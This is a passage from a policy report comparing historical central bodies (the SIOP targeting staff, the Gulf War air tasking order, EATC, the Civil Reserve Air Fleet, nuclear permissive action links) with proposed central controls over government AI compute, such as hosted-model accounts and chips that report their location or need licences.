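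The table compares the force with the two intelligence directors. The last column covers the powers reported by early December 2026, and the unpublished details of the charter could change it.

| Power over the agencies' assets | Director of Central Intelligence, just before the 2004 law | Director of National Intelligence | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how they are used | Partly: little insight into spending outside the CIA | Yes in law: access to intelligence and a duty to audit programmes | Not reported for agencies; a system for warnings from companies is in preparation |
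| Fund or defund them | Partly: prepared the budget, but a department could block transfers | Partly: determines the budget, but can move little without consent | No |
| Assign their tasks | Partly: set priorities | Partly: broad wording, with an exception for the Pentagon | No |
| Halt them | Only in the CIA | Partly: a joint say over major purchases | No |
| Appoint or remove those who run them | Only in the CIA; could object to some Pentagon choices | Partly: can veto some candidates but not dismiss them | No |

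On this evidence, the force has at most begun to acquire one power, the ability to see what others are doing, and so far it has directed that at companies rather than federal agencies. A separate presidential memorandum covers the national security agencies' compute. Two Democratic members of Congress quoted by the Hindustan Times made similar complaints about the force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted it would produce concrete protections.

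The force's members, however, have considerable powers in their other jobs. Hegseth can give orders to the NSA, Ferguson leads an agency that can take companies to court, and Clayton still determines the national intelligence budget. Clayton's force could therefore work like the NRO's committee after 1965, if its senior members attend and agree. But it has no shared budget to divide, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so a member who objects can take the dispute to them.

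The force also has little time, because the White House set it up for only 120 days, ending around 12 February 2027. Unless Trump extends that period, the force will have less than two weeks after the companies' January deadline to check whether they met it.

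## When has a central body directed forces it did not own?

The Director of National Intelligence has some say over the agencies' budgets but little over their daily work. Several other central bodies have had more control over daily operations than over budgets. They decided where aircraft and missiles would go, while other organisations owned and crewed them and usually paid the bills. These bodies achieved more than AFSA or the NPOESS committee, although one wrote a war plan that frightened the president who had authorised its work.

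### The bomber commander's second job

By the late 1950s the Air Force had nuclear bombers and was adding long-range missiles. The Navy had nuclear-armed aircraft on carriers and would soon have Polaris missiles on submarines. Each command made its own plans, so several could aim at the same target. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) explains that coordination conferences had failed to stop the overlap.

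The Air Force wanted a single command over all these weapons, including the Navy's submarines. The Navy and the Marine Corps wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where each service had a voice, to take charge of the planning. In August 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates sent the White House a proposed compromise with his *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*. He would give the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's bomber and missile force, a second job as Director of Strategic Target Planning rather than create a new command. The director would lead a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, with officers from all the services and a deputy from outside the Air Force.

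This staff would write a national target list and a Single Integrated Operational Plan, which matched each target with weapons, routes and times. Other commanders kept their forces and told the director which ones they could commit. Once they had committed a force, the plan took priority over other uses of it, and they could not schedule their own attacks on the listed targets. If a commander disagreed with the director over tactics, the director decided the matter so that the staff could finish the plan. The director then reported the disagreement to the Joint Chiefs, who had to approve the finished plan. The draft stated that the director's duties did "not include command authority".

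Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his objections to President Eisenhower. His own account is in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*. Burke accepted that there should be one plan. But he argued that SAC would not choose the same targets as the Joint Chiefs' own staff, and that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to check a plan they could not have written themselves. He also thought it wrong for one commander to fix every route and timing for another's forces. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former head of the Air Force, told Eisenhower that the Navy would wreck the scheme unless the president made an irrevocable decision.

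Eisenhower wanted central planning only for the first strike, roughly the first 24 hours of a war. He let the work begin as a trial and put off a final decision. The new staff kept writing the plan until the end of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*.

SAC had won the job partly because of its computers. That October a Navy investigation found that SAC used them for less than 5% of its targeting work. By then Burke had decided to cooperate and to send some of his best officers to SAC's headquarters in Omaha. One strong reason, which he explained in his *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, was that the size of the target list would largely determine how many weapons the country needed in future and would affect which kinds it bought. The targeting staff had no budget to hand out, but a service that stayed away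 would have let the Air Force shape the case for everyone's weapons.

### How the first plan turned out

Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960 to review the plan. Burke reports that they approved it after a smooth presentation but before the target list was available. All the commanders agreed it was better than the earlier, loosely coordinated plans. Air Force officers held every key post on the staff except the deputy's, and nearly all of them also had jobs at SAC.

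Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had visited Omaha the month before. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he judged the plan the best that could be expected and recommended putting it into effect. But he found that its methods for choosing targets and assessing damage were "a refinement, a combination and expansion of earlier SAC plans". He also thought the staff's computer calculations mattered much less than the many human judgements around them.

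The U.S. war plan would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in a full attack launched before a Soviet strike. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimate that about half the Soviet population and 104 million people in China would die.

Much of the excess came from demands for near-certainty. The rules required at least a 75% chance that the weapons needed for a target would arrive, but the planners raised this to 97% for 202 aiming points. If a target needs one weapon and each weapon has a 75% chance of arriving, sending one meets the minimum. Sending two gives a 94% chance that at least one arrives, so reaching 97% takes three, and at least two of the three would usually arrive.

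More generally, if each weapon succeeds with probability p, the number needed for an overall probability P is:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief, told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force needed, while raising it to 99% would double it. The formula gives almost exactly those ratios.

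Burke objected that the planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. They also counted a miss as doing no damage, although he pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". The planners' standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, although a 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki itself. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, feared that fallout would endanger his own side. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power, the director, reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan".

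Eisenhower told an aide that the plan's overkill had frightened the devil out of him, but he was about to leave office, and the plan took effect on 1 April 1961. McNamara pressed for more options. According to Burr, the next version included some, which one insider later called "five choices for massive retaliation", but the basic structure changed little until the late 1970s.

The targeting staff passes the test of consolidation in practice, at least for planning, because it assigned targets to Navy weapons under rules that the head of the Navy opposed. It could do this partly because one of the operating agencies, the Air Force, had become the centre. Alonso and colleagues' model assumes an impartial headquarters, but this one turned the Air Force's habits into national policy. Nobody ever carried out the plan, so we cannot know whether commanders would have followed it in a war. That would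 also have depended on who held the weapons and could unlock them.

### A daily order for the Gulf War

In 1991 an American air commander had to get several services to carry out a common plan every day for six weeks. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of US Central Command, put Lieutenant General Charles Horner of the Air Force in charge of planning and coordinating the air effort. Horner's main instrument was the air tasking order, which set each unit's targets, attack times, and supporting tankers and escorts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Command and Control a War* describes the order as a 600-page computer printout.

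The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by a civilian scholar, gives the fullest account of how the order worked. Horner's planners had a system designed for 1,500 to 2,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) a day, with a maximum of 2,400. About ten days into the war, they needed an order covering more than 3,000. The control centre grew from about 300 people in peacetime to nearly 2,000.

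Horner's formal authority had gaps. Under a 1986 agreement between the services, the Marine commander kept operational control of Marine aircraft and had to offer only the sorties his own troops did not need. The agreement also said it did not limit the overall commander's right to assign missions, so the Air Force and the Marines could interpret it differently. If commanders disagreed about how to attack enemy forces and supplies behind the front, Horner could make them consult each other but could not "compel agreement", so Schwarzkopf had to decide.

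Horner won several disputes. He thought one Navy admiral was proposing separate zones for Navy and Air Force aircraft, as in the Vietnam War, and he refused. The survey suggests that he may have misread the proposal. Later Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, the Navy commander, wanted Schwarzkopf, not Horner, to issue the rules on when Navy fighters over the Persian Gulf could open fire. Horner told him to appeal to Schwarzkopf, who heard both men and sided with Horner.

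Horner could also offer missions on the order air cover, electronic jamming and coordination with the many other aircraft in the sky. *Responsive Air Support*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the single order with lowering the risk that allied forces would shoot at each other. A squadron that ignored the order would have endangered its own crews, a risk that a listening station had not run by ignoring AFSA.

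### How the Marines and the Navy worked around it

The Marines brought nearly 400 aircraft to the Gulf, according to Marine Corps University. Their air commander, Lieutenant General Royal Moore, later admitted he had "kind of gamed" the tasking process. He entered far more sorties than he expected to need, enough to have aircraft overhead every seven minutes, and then cancelled many of them. All the sorties were on the tasking order, but Moore decided at the last moment how to use them. From late January, the Marine air wing increasingly opted out of the process.

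Moore complained that the order responded badly to a fast-moving battle, and its timetable supports his complaint. Under a procedure that Schwarzkopf introduced on 31 January, Horner and Schwarzkopf's deputy made an initial proposal for dividing sorties among the ground commanders 72 hours ahead and a final recommendation 48 hours ahead. The Marines' resistance also fits Wilson's view that agencies fight hardest for their critical tasks. Marine doctrine treats air support for Marine infantry as part of a single air-ground force, so Horner was asking for something close to the Marines' reason for having aircraft.

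An Air Force liaison officer reported that the Navy's staff got around the regular process by creating a category of "Fleet Defense" sorties, which let the Navy strike targets that mattered to it but that the process had ignored. Arthur had some reason to complain. On 23 January he told Horner that late orders were "driving all of us to distraction" and that nobody was attacking the Iraqi aircraft that threatened his ships. The carriers also had no terminals that could receive the orders electronically, so someone had to fly them out every day.

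Some departures from the plan had causes other than defiance. For one mission in early February, Horner's planners switched a group of Air Force bombers from aircraft shelters to chemical weapons bunkers at an Iraqi airfield, but the printed order still sent most of them to the shelters, apparently because nobody had told the people who printed it. A week later, eight pairs of Air Force fighters were due to get their targets in flight from a radar aircraft. Two pairs never took off and three could not make contact, so only three missions went as planned. Even when the Air Force directed its own squadrons, its orders were only a rough guide to what happened.

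Horner tolerated a good deal of evasion. He offered to trade Air Force sorties for Marine ones, and Moore says they made such trades throughout the war. Horner could be this lenient because he had plenty of aircraft and a weak opponent. He said afterwards that he never had to choose between saving a French, a Marine or a Saudi brigade, and that such choices would have been much harder. The U.S. Air Force's survey similarly concludes that overwhelming air superiority reduced competition among services and allies. With half as many aircraft available, Moore's spare sorties might have cost some other unit its air support.

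### Aircraft that their owners can take back

The European Air Transport Command (EATC) has to work with owners that nobody can order to cooperate. It opened at Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, in September 2010 with four member states and now has seven: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. Italy's 31 aircraft brought the fleet to more than 220, according to Defense Mirror's *Italy Transfers Authority Of 31 Military Air Transport Aircraft To EATC*. In a fact sheet, EATC (2018) said the fleet had more than 20 types of aircraft and made up over 60% of Europe's military transport aircraft.

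Members transfer operational control of these aircraft to the command but keep ownership and their national chains of command. EATC plans each mission, chooses the most suitable aircraft from the whole fleet and controls the flight. The Bundeswehr's *European Air Transport Command* explains that EATC combines members' flights so that aircraft do not fly the same route in parallel or return empty. EATC also manages air-to-air refuelling and patient evacuation.

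An EATC member can take an aircraft back at any time without explaining why. Officers known as "red card holders" also uphold any limits their governments place on the use of their aircraft, as EATC's *The Heart and Soul of Air Mobility* (2021) describes. In another article, EATC (2021) says this right of recall persuaded members to hand over the vast majority of their aircraft.

EATC has an interest in praising its own design, but history gives its claim some support. Wikiwand's *European Air Transport Command* describes an earlier body, the European Airlift Centre of 2003, which gained more responsibility for planning on paper, but governments declined to give it enough authority. The comparison is imperfect because by 2006 France and Germany had also decided they wanted a proper multinational command.

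Strictly speaking, EATC fails the test of consolidation in practice, because it cannot make an aircraft fly a mission its owner opposes. But it assigns tasks every day, which AFSA often could not do. Its weakness is that members may all need their aircraft in the same crisis, so the shared fleet could shrink just as demand for it rises. How often and in what circumstances members have recalled aircraft would be a better measure of the command's authority than the rule itself.

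### Airliners on contract

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet lets the Pentagon call up aircraft and crews that belong to American airlines, which pledge them by contract. To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must commit 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four complete crews for each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation*. In August 2021 the fleet had 24 airlines and 450 aircraft.

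The Pentagon secures this commitment by letting airlines that pledge aircraft compete for its peacetime passenger and cargo contracts, as the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains. During a call-up, Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, guarantees each aircraft at least 12 hours of use a day. The government therefore pays for emergency access to the aircraft instead of buying them, and a similar arrangement might work for commercial compute.

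The head of US Transportation Command, the joint headquarters for military transport, can activate the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises, according to JD Supra's *What Is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Stage II is for a major war and Stage III for a national mobilisation, and each stage adds aircraft. Airlines have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get ready, depending on the stage. The military assigns the missions, but the airlines still operate and maintain the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It's Been Activated*.

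The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times:

- **The Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991.** Stage I gave the military access to 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. In January 1991 it added Stage II without warning, which raised the limits to 77 and 39.
- **The invasion of Iraq, 2003.** Accounts differ on when this activation began. The Congressional Research Service gives February 2002, while The War Zone gives 2003, which fits better with an invasion that began that March.
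- **The evacuation of Kabul, August 2021.** The Pentagon activated Stage I.

Air & Space Forces Magazine also counts the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, but the government created the fleet only after that airlift.

Aviation Today (2021) reports that all the airlines called up for Kabul issued statements of support, so the evacuation is weak evidence that the Pentagon could have overcome a refusal. However, an airline that refused would have broken its contract and risked its military business. The bargain also depends on the airlines' finances. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a couple of them were struggling to replace old aircraft, though he did not expect any to leave the programme.

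### Did they succeed by asking for less?

| Power over the forces | Targeting staff, from 1960 | Gulf War air commander | European Air Transport Command | Transportation Command, over airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how they are used | Partly: commanders reported what they could commit | Partly: mission reports were often incomplete | Yes, for transferred aircraft | Yes, on military missions |
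| Fund or defund them | No | No | No | Partly: peacetime business |
| Assign their tasks | Yes, for the first strike, if the Joint Chiefs approved | Mostly, but the Marines kept many sorties | Yes, until a member recalls an aircraft | Yes, after a call-up |
| Halt them | No | Partly: could drop missions from the order | Only the missions it runs | Only military missions |
| Appoint or remove those who run them | Only on its own staff | Only in Air Force units | No | No |

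All four bodies could assign tasks but had little other power. A common plan does not explain their success, because the Army and Navy code-breakers had one in 1946 and their coordinator still could not direct them. Airlines agree to terms in advance but learn their missions only when they are called up.

A narrow task is a better explanation. The targeting staff planned only the opening strike, EATC handles transport and a few related services, and the airliners carry people and cargo. Horner had by far the widest task, and his case also had the most evasion, although the 1986 agreement would have given the Marines a way to avoid his direction even if his task had been narrower.

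Offering owners benefits and a right to withdraw matters most when no common superior can give them orders. Eisenhower and Schwarzkopf could settle disputes between services, so they did not have to offer anything in return for consent. Nobody can give orders to both France and Germany, so EATC lets each member use the whole fleet and leave if it chooses. Airlines receive money and can leave the programme, but not during a call-up.

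These bodies probably gained acceptance by asking for less than full control. Gates got a single war plan only after he dropped the idea of a single command, and European governments gave EATC operational control that they had withheld from its predecessor. But asking for less is not enough by itself. AFSA left the services their stations, crews and most of their independence, and the services still frustrated it.

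These arrangements differed in what happened when somebody objected. On AFSA's council, a service could block an important decision by withholding its vote. In Omaha, the director settled the point and the plan went forward unless the Joint Chiefs overturned it. To stop a decision, a European government has to recall its aircraft, and an airline has to break a contract. In every arrangement except AFSA's, the central body's decision stands until an owner acts to stop it, as was also true for the NSA after 1952.

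That advantage is least useful in an emergency, when owners have the strongest reasons to act. A government that needs its transport aircraft for its own troops will take them back from EATC, and Moore stopped relying on the tasking order as the ground war approached. The airline contracts are the exception, because the Pentagon wrote them for emergencies and pays for them even in years without one.

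## Can technical locks give the centre control that orders do not?

The targeting staff in Omaha could assign a target to a Navy missile, but it did not hold the missile and had no physical way to stop its crew. In the 1960s the US government began fitting coded locks to some nuclear weapons, so that the troops who held a weapon could not use it until somebody else gave them the code. Engineers and legislators now propose similar controls for AI. A lock acts on the asset itself, so it can stop an agency that would ignore an order, but it cannot make the agency act.

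### How the civilians lost the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), unless the president directed it to hand some over. The armed services asked for the weapons in 1948, as tension rose over Berlin. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes the argument before President Truman that July. Defense Secretary Forrestal said that whoever would have to use the bomb should hold it, and that divided responsibility could cause fatal confusion during an attack. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon. Truman, who had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one, sided with Lilienthal.

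The bombs of the time had removable nuclear cores, which let presidents hand custody to the military in stages. In June 1950 the AEC transferred 90 bombs without cores for training. Nine complete bombs followed in April 1951, and in 1953 President Eisenhower let the military take cores to some overseas sites. The figures below come from Wainstein and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from them.

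| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | Under 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

According to Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012), the military held about 90% of the US nuclear stockpile by 1961, and no single decision brought this about.

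The table probably understates the military's hold in the earlier years. By 1950 military technicians were already inspecting and maintaining most of the AEC's weapons, and in March 1951 the AEC's chairman said its custody had become an empty concept. According to a paper attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which reached the White House in 1961, the AEC accepted military officers as its "custodians" from 1956. An AEC weapon could therefore be kept on a military base in an officer's care.

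The services' best argument was speed. In 1953 the AEC estimated that an order to release the weapons would reach a storage site 12 minutes after the president gave it, but the Pentagon thought this assumed ideal conditions. Divided custody then became harder because newer bombs had their cores sealed inside. Wellerstein argues that designers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had still been the priority.

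### Token custody in Europe

In December 1957 NATO's leaders decided to set up stocks of American nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law did not let a foreign government possess them. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) records that the Pentagon counted a weapon as in American custody if nobody could get at it without authorisation except by force. For weapons that took longer to launch, such as short-range missiles, an American custodian could withhold an essential part, usually a plug that armed the warhead. But NATO's commander wanted some allied aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, and fitting the withheld part could take too long.

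In November and December 1960 a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the NATO bases. It found American weapons already mounted on allied aircraft and missiles, and doubted that this was legal. In a closed hearing two years later (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), Chet Holifield, who led the group, called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part". His group had worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. At one base, the link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial telephone lines.

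The physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, suggested an electronic device, later called a permissive action link, whose master control would stay with Americans. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those American forces held. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected installation to take until August 1964.

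The locks were simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received the right number. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a combination lock. The arming plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would go into safes that could destroy their contents.

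Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a deranged individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, and make a captured weapon useless to its captor. He thought the proposed locks would stop a deranged individual and deter troops. They could not fully protect a captured weapon, because a captor could try to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet built a weapon that would destroy itself in response.

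### Who keeps the number

A lock stops the troops who hold a bomb from using it, though they can still keep everyone else away from it. This is an exception to the rule that whoever holds an asset prevails when no agreement covers the situation. An allied colonel who seized a locked bomb in a coup would have gained much less than one who seized an unlocked bomb.

The lock gives the centre only one of the five powers, the power to halt. That power is unusually strong because the weapon can't be used unless the centre acts. The centre still needs other means to find out where the weapon is, fund it and choose its crew. Once the crew has the number, the centre depends on orders again, because the number doesn't make the crew attack the assigned target, or attack at all.

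Even this one power belongs to whoever keeps the number. Wiesner wrote that the number could be held "at any echelon of command", and that in an emergency the government could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the old arrangement. The same lock could therefore put the president, a general in Paris or a junior officer beside the bomb in control. The AEC, which had lost custody of the weapons, did not regain control by developing the locks, because Wiesner expected a military headquarters to send the numbers.

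The Joint Chiefs disliked the idea of technical locks. A National Security Archive briefing, reprinted as OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, describes a paper in which they found nothing wrong with the existing arrangements. They were suspicious of any device that might bypass the established chain of command. At the 1962 hearing their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, warned that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" by a device that the government had rushed into service. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the numbers for the locks, or if communications failed, the troops would have weapons they could not use.

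His objection was not only a defence of military independence, since Holifield, whose committee had recommended the locks, also opposed putting them on weapons aboard American ships. Holifield thought theft was unlikely there and saw a real danger that the locks would cause delay. The locks also appealed to the Pentagon. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that commanders wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them. Locked weapons were safer to put there. The centre may therefore hand out an asset more freely if it can lock it.

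### Eight zeros

The best-known evidence on how strictly the military used its codes concerns American Minuteman missiles in their silos. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that until 1977 the panel for unlocking the missiles was permanently set to 00000000, and that the crews knew this, so the code kept nobody out. The Pentagon denied this, telling Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

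Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that instructs crews to leave the switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The zeros could have been a resting position, with a different code for wartime, but he also reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering another number. His strongest evidence is the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes removing the code from the launch centres and ending their independent ability to launch. So whatever the digits were, the crews had the code before 1977 and had to receive it from outside afterwards.

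The command made this change largely to solve a problem of its own. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one member of each pair sleep on duty, so it needed a real technical lock to replace the second person's oversight. According to an Air Force account, the NSA and US Strategic Command now supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman III missiles.

Bellovin's correction is that the Minuteman code controlled the launching of the missile, whereas a permissive action link is inside the weapon. The locks in Europe were meant mainly to stop captors and allies from using the weapons, not to restrain disobedient American launch crews. Blair's story is therefore weak evidence about how carefully anyone guarded the codes in Europe, but it does show that a lock can pass inspection for years without restraining the people it is supposed to restrain.

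### Hosted and installed AI models

An account is the closest thing in everyday AI to a permissive action link. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, every request from an official must go through those computers with valid credentials, and whoever controls the credentials can refuse the next request. Suppose the compute office from the invented case holds one contract for several agencies and issues their accounts. It could suspend the signals agency's access in minutes, cap its use, or give the mapping agency priority during a shortage.

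A hosted model can also log who used it, when and how much, which lets the office monitor use in a way the nuclear lock never did. The log would not show what an analyst did with the answers, though, and an intelligence agency would have good reasons to keep the text of its requests from outsiders. The office might have to settle for totals, from which it could tell that an agency's use had tripled but not whether the work was urgent.

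These powers belong first to the company that runs the computers. The central office has them only if its contract obliges the company to follow its instructions, and the company may be able to cut off both the office and the agency. The Pentagon has a worry similar to Lemnitzer's, that a supplier might cut off access during an operation. A federal rule now forbids vendors to disable a military AI system.

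When a model is installed on machines that an agency's own staff run, the agency has more control over it than the centre does. The agency has a copy of the weights, the numbers set in training, so it can keep using the model after the office cancels its accounts. It also keeps the logs. Secret networks with no link to the internet often require this arrangement, so the centre is likely to have the least technical control over the most sensitive work. The maker could encrypt the weights and require a key to run them, but somebody would have to keep the key, which again raises Wiesner's question about echelons.

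Some of the infrastructure for central accounts already exists. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil hub gives its users a shared portal to AI models. Having a single office hold the accounts of every national security agency would be a much larger step, and a shared portal does little to control an agency that also has its own model.

### Chips that report where they are

Proposals for controls on AI chips come mainly from the effort to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring such checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

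One method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. If the answer takes t seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An answer that reaches a server in Singapore after 5 milliseconds must come from within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby. A slow one proves little, because a busy network also causes delay.

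Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can identify and locate a customer's chips. At the end of November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

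In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that of course they could do it, although they put nothing in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) takes his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but its later announcement weakens the technical objection.

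The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a better objection, which is that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A feature that could switch chips off would be riskier still, because an enemy who gained control of it could disable a whole data centre.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to study further measures, including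 tamper protection and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of job a chip is doing. The department could later require some of these measures.

None of this would help the compute office much in its dispute with the signals agency, because everyone knows where those 10,000 chips are and the argument is about what they are used for. Workload verification would address that more directly, but the bill would only order a study of it. And because the bill deals with exports, a central office that wanted such features in American government data centres would probably have to ask for them when buying the chips.

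### Chips that need permission to run

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it, as Infobae points out. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. This is much closer to a permissive action link, but as of December 2026 it is still a proposal.

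The table shows what each control would let a central office do, assuming that the office, rather than the supplier or the agency, holds the codes, accounts or licences.

| Power | Coded lock on a weapon | Accounts for a hosted model | Chip that reports its location | Chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how the asset is used | No | Yes, as far as the logs go | Location only | Little: which chips have valid licences |
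| Fund or defund it | No | Partly: can ration paid use | No | No |
| Assign its tasks | No | Partly: can set quotas and priorities | No | No |
| Halt it | Yes, until the centre releases the code | Yes | No | Yes, once the licence runs out |
| Appoint or remove those who run it | No | No | No | No |

The nuclear comparison makes AI locks look more practical than they are, because a crew can guard a bomb for years without needing the unlock code, while agencies use AI models constantly. A central office that considered each request before granting permission would bring their work to a stop, so it would have to grant permission in advance and withdraw it only in exceptional cases. Similarly, the centre in Aghion and Tirole's model can stop a project but does so only to avoid a large loss. The lock would protect against a dangerous AI model, but it would be a clumsy way to decide who gets 1,000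 chips.

Unlike a bomb, a model's weights can also be copied. The theft leaves the original in place, and the thief can make more copies, which work just as well without the central accounts. Chips can't be duplicated this way, and a stolen model still needs them to run, so the chip is the better place for a lock. But a licence requirement would not affect chips already in use without the feature, unless their makers could add it afterwards.

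Lemnitzer's objection applies fully to licences. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips needs a licence from the compute office, the expiry dates are spread evenly, and the office renews each licence only on the day it runs out. A short licence lets the office stop a disobedient agency quickly, but it also makes the data centre depend on an unbroken link to the office.

| Length of licence | Longest wait before a refused chip stops | Chips that stop if the link fails for two days |
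|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | All 10,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 2,900 |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 670 |

Early renewal would protect the chips from a broken link, but it would also let a disobedient agency keep running them for longer. With 30-day licences, about two-thirds of the signals agency's chips would still be running at the end of a ten-day emergency, even if the office refused every renewal from the first morning. With one-day licences, refusal would stop all the chips by the second day, but a cut cable could disrupt the agency's work as much as a deliberate refusal. The office could keep a backup code at the data centre for such failures, but it would then have to decide whether to trust the signals agency with it.

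## Does moving the assets into one organisation solve the problem?

A lock leaves the asset with the agency that runs it. A government can go further by moving the equipment, staff and contracts into the central body, so that no separate agency can refuse an order. In 1946 advisers to the US State Department proposed that a single authority take over every dangerous atomic plant in the world. That authority was never created, but the United States later merged its mapping and imagery agencies, and China merged its military space and cyber units. Similar proposals for frontier AI have appeared since 2024.

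### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how nations could jointly control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who would later argue with Forrestal over custody of American bombs, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They first considered a system in which nations would keep their own atomic plants and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants unanimously concluded that this would fail (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

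Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb share many steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's operators intended. They would need to know as much as the operators, who might be hiding a new method. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers checking other people's work. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and so challenge the host government's honesty. Nations that suspected each other of cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

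The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that can be turned into bomb material using uranium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still run research reactors, and later some power stations, with material leased from the Authority.

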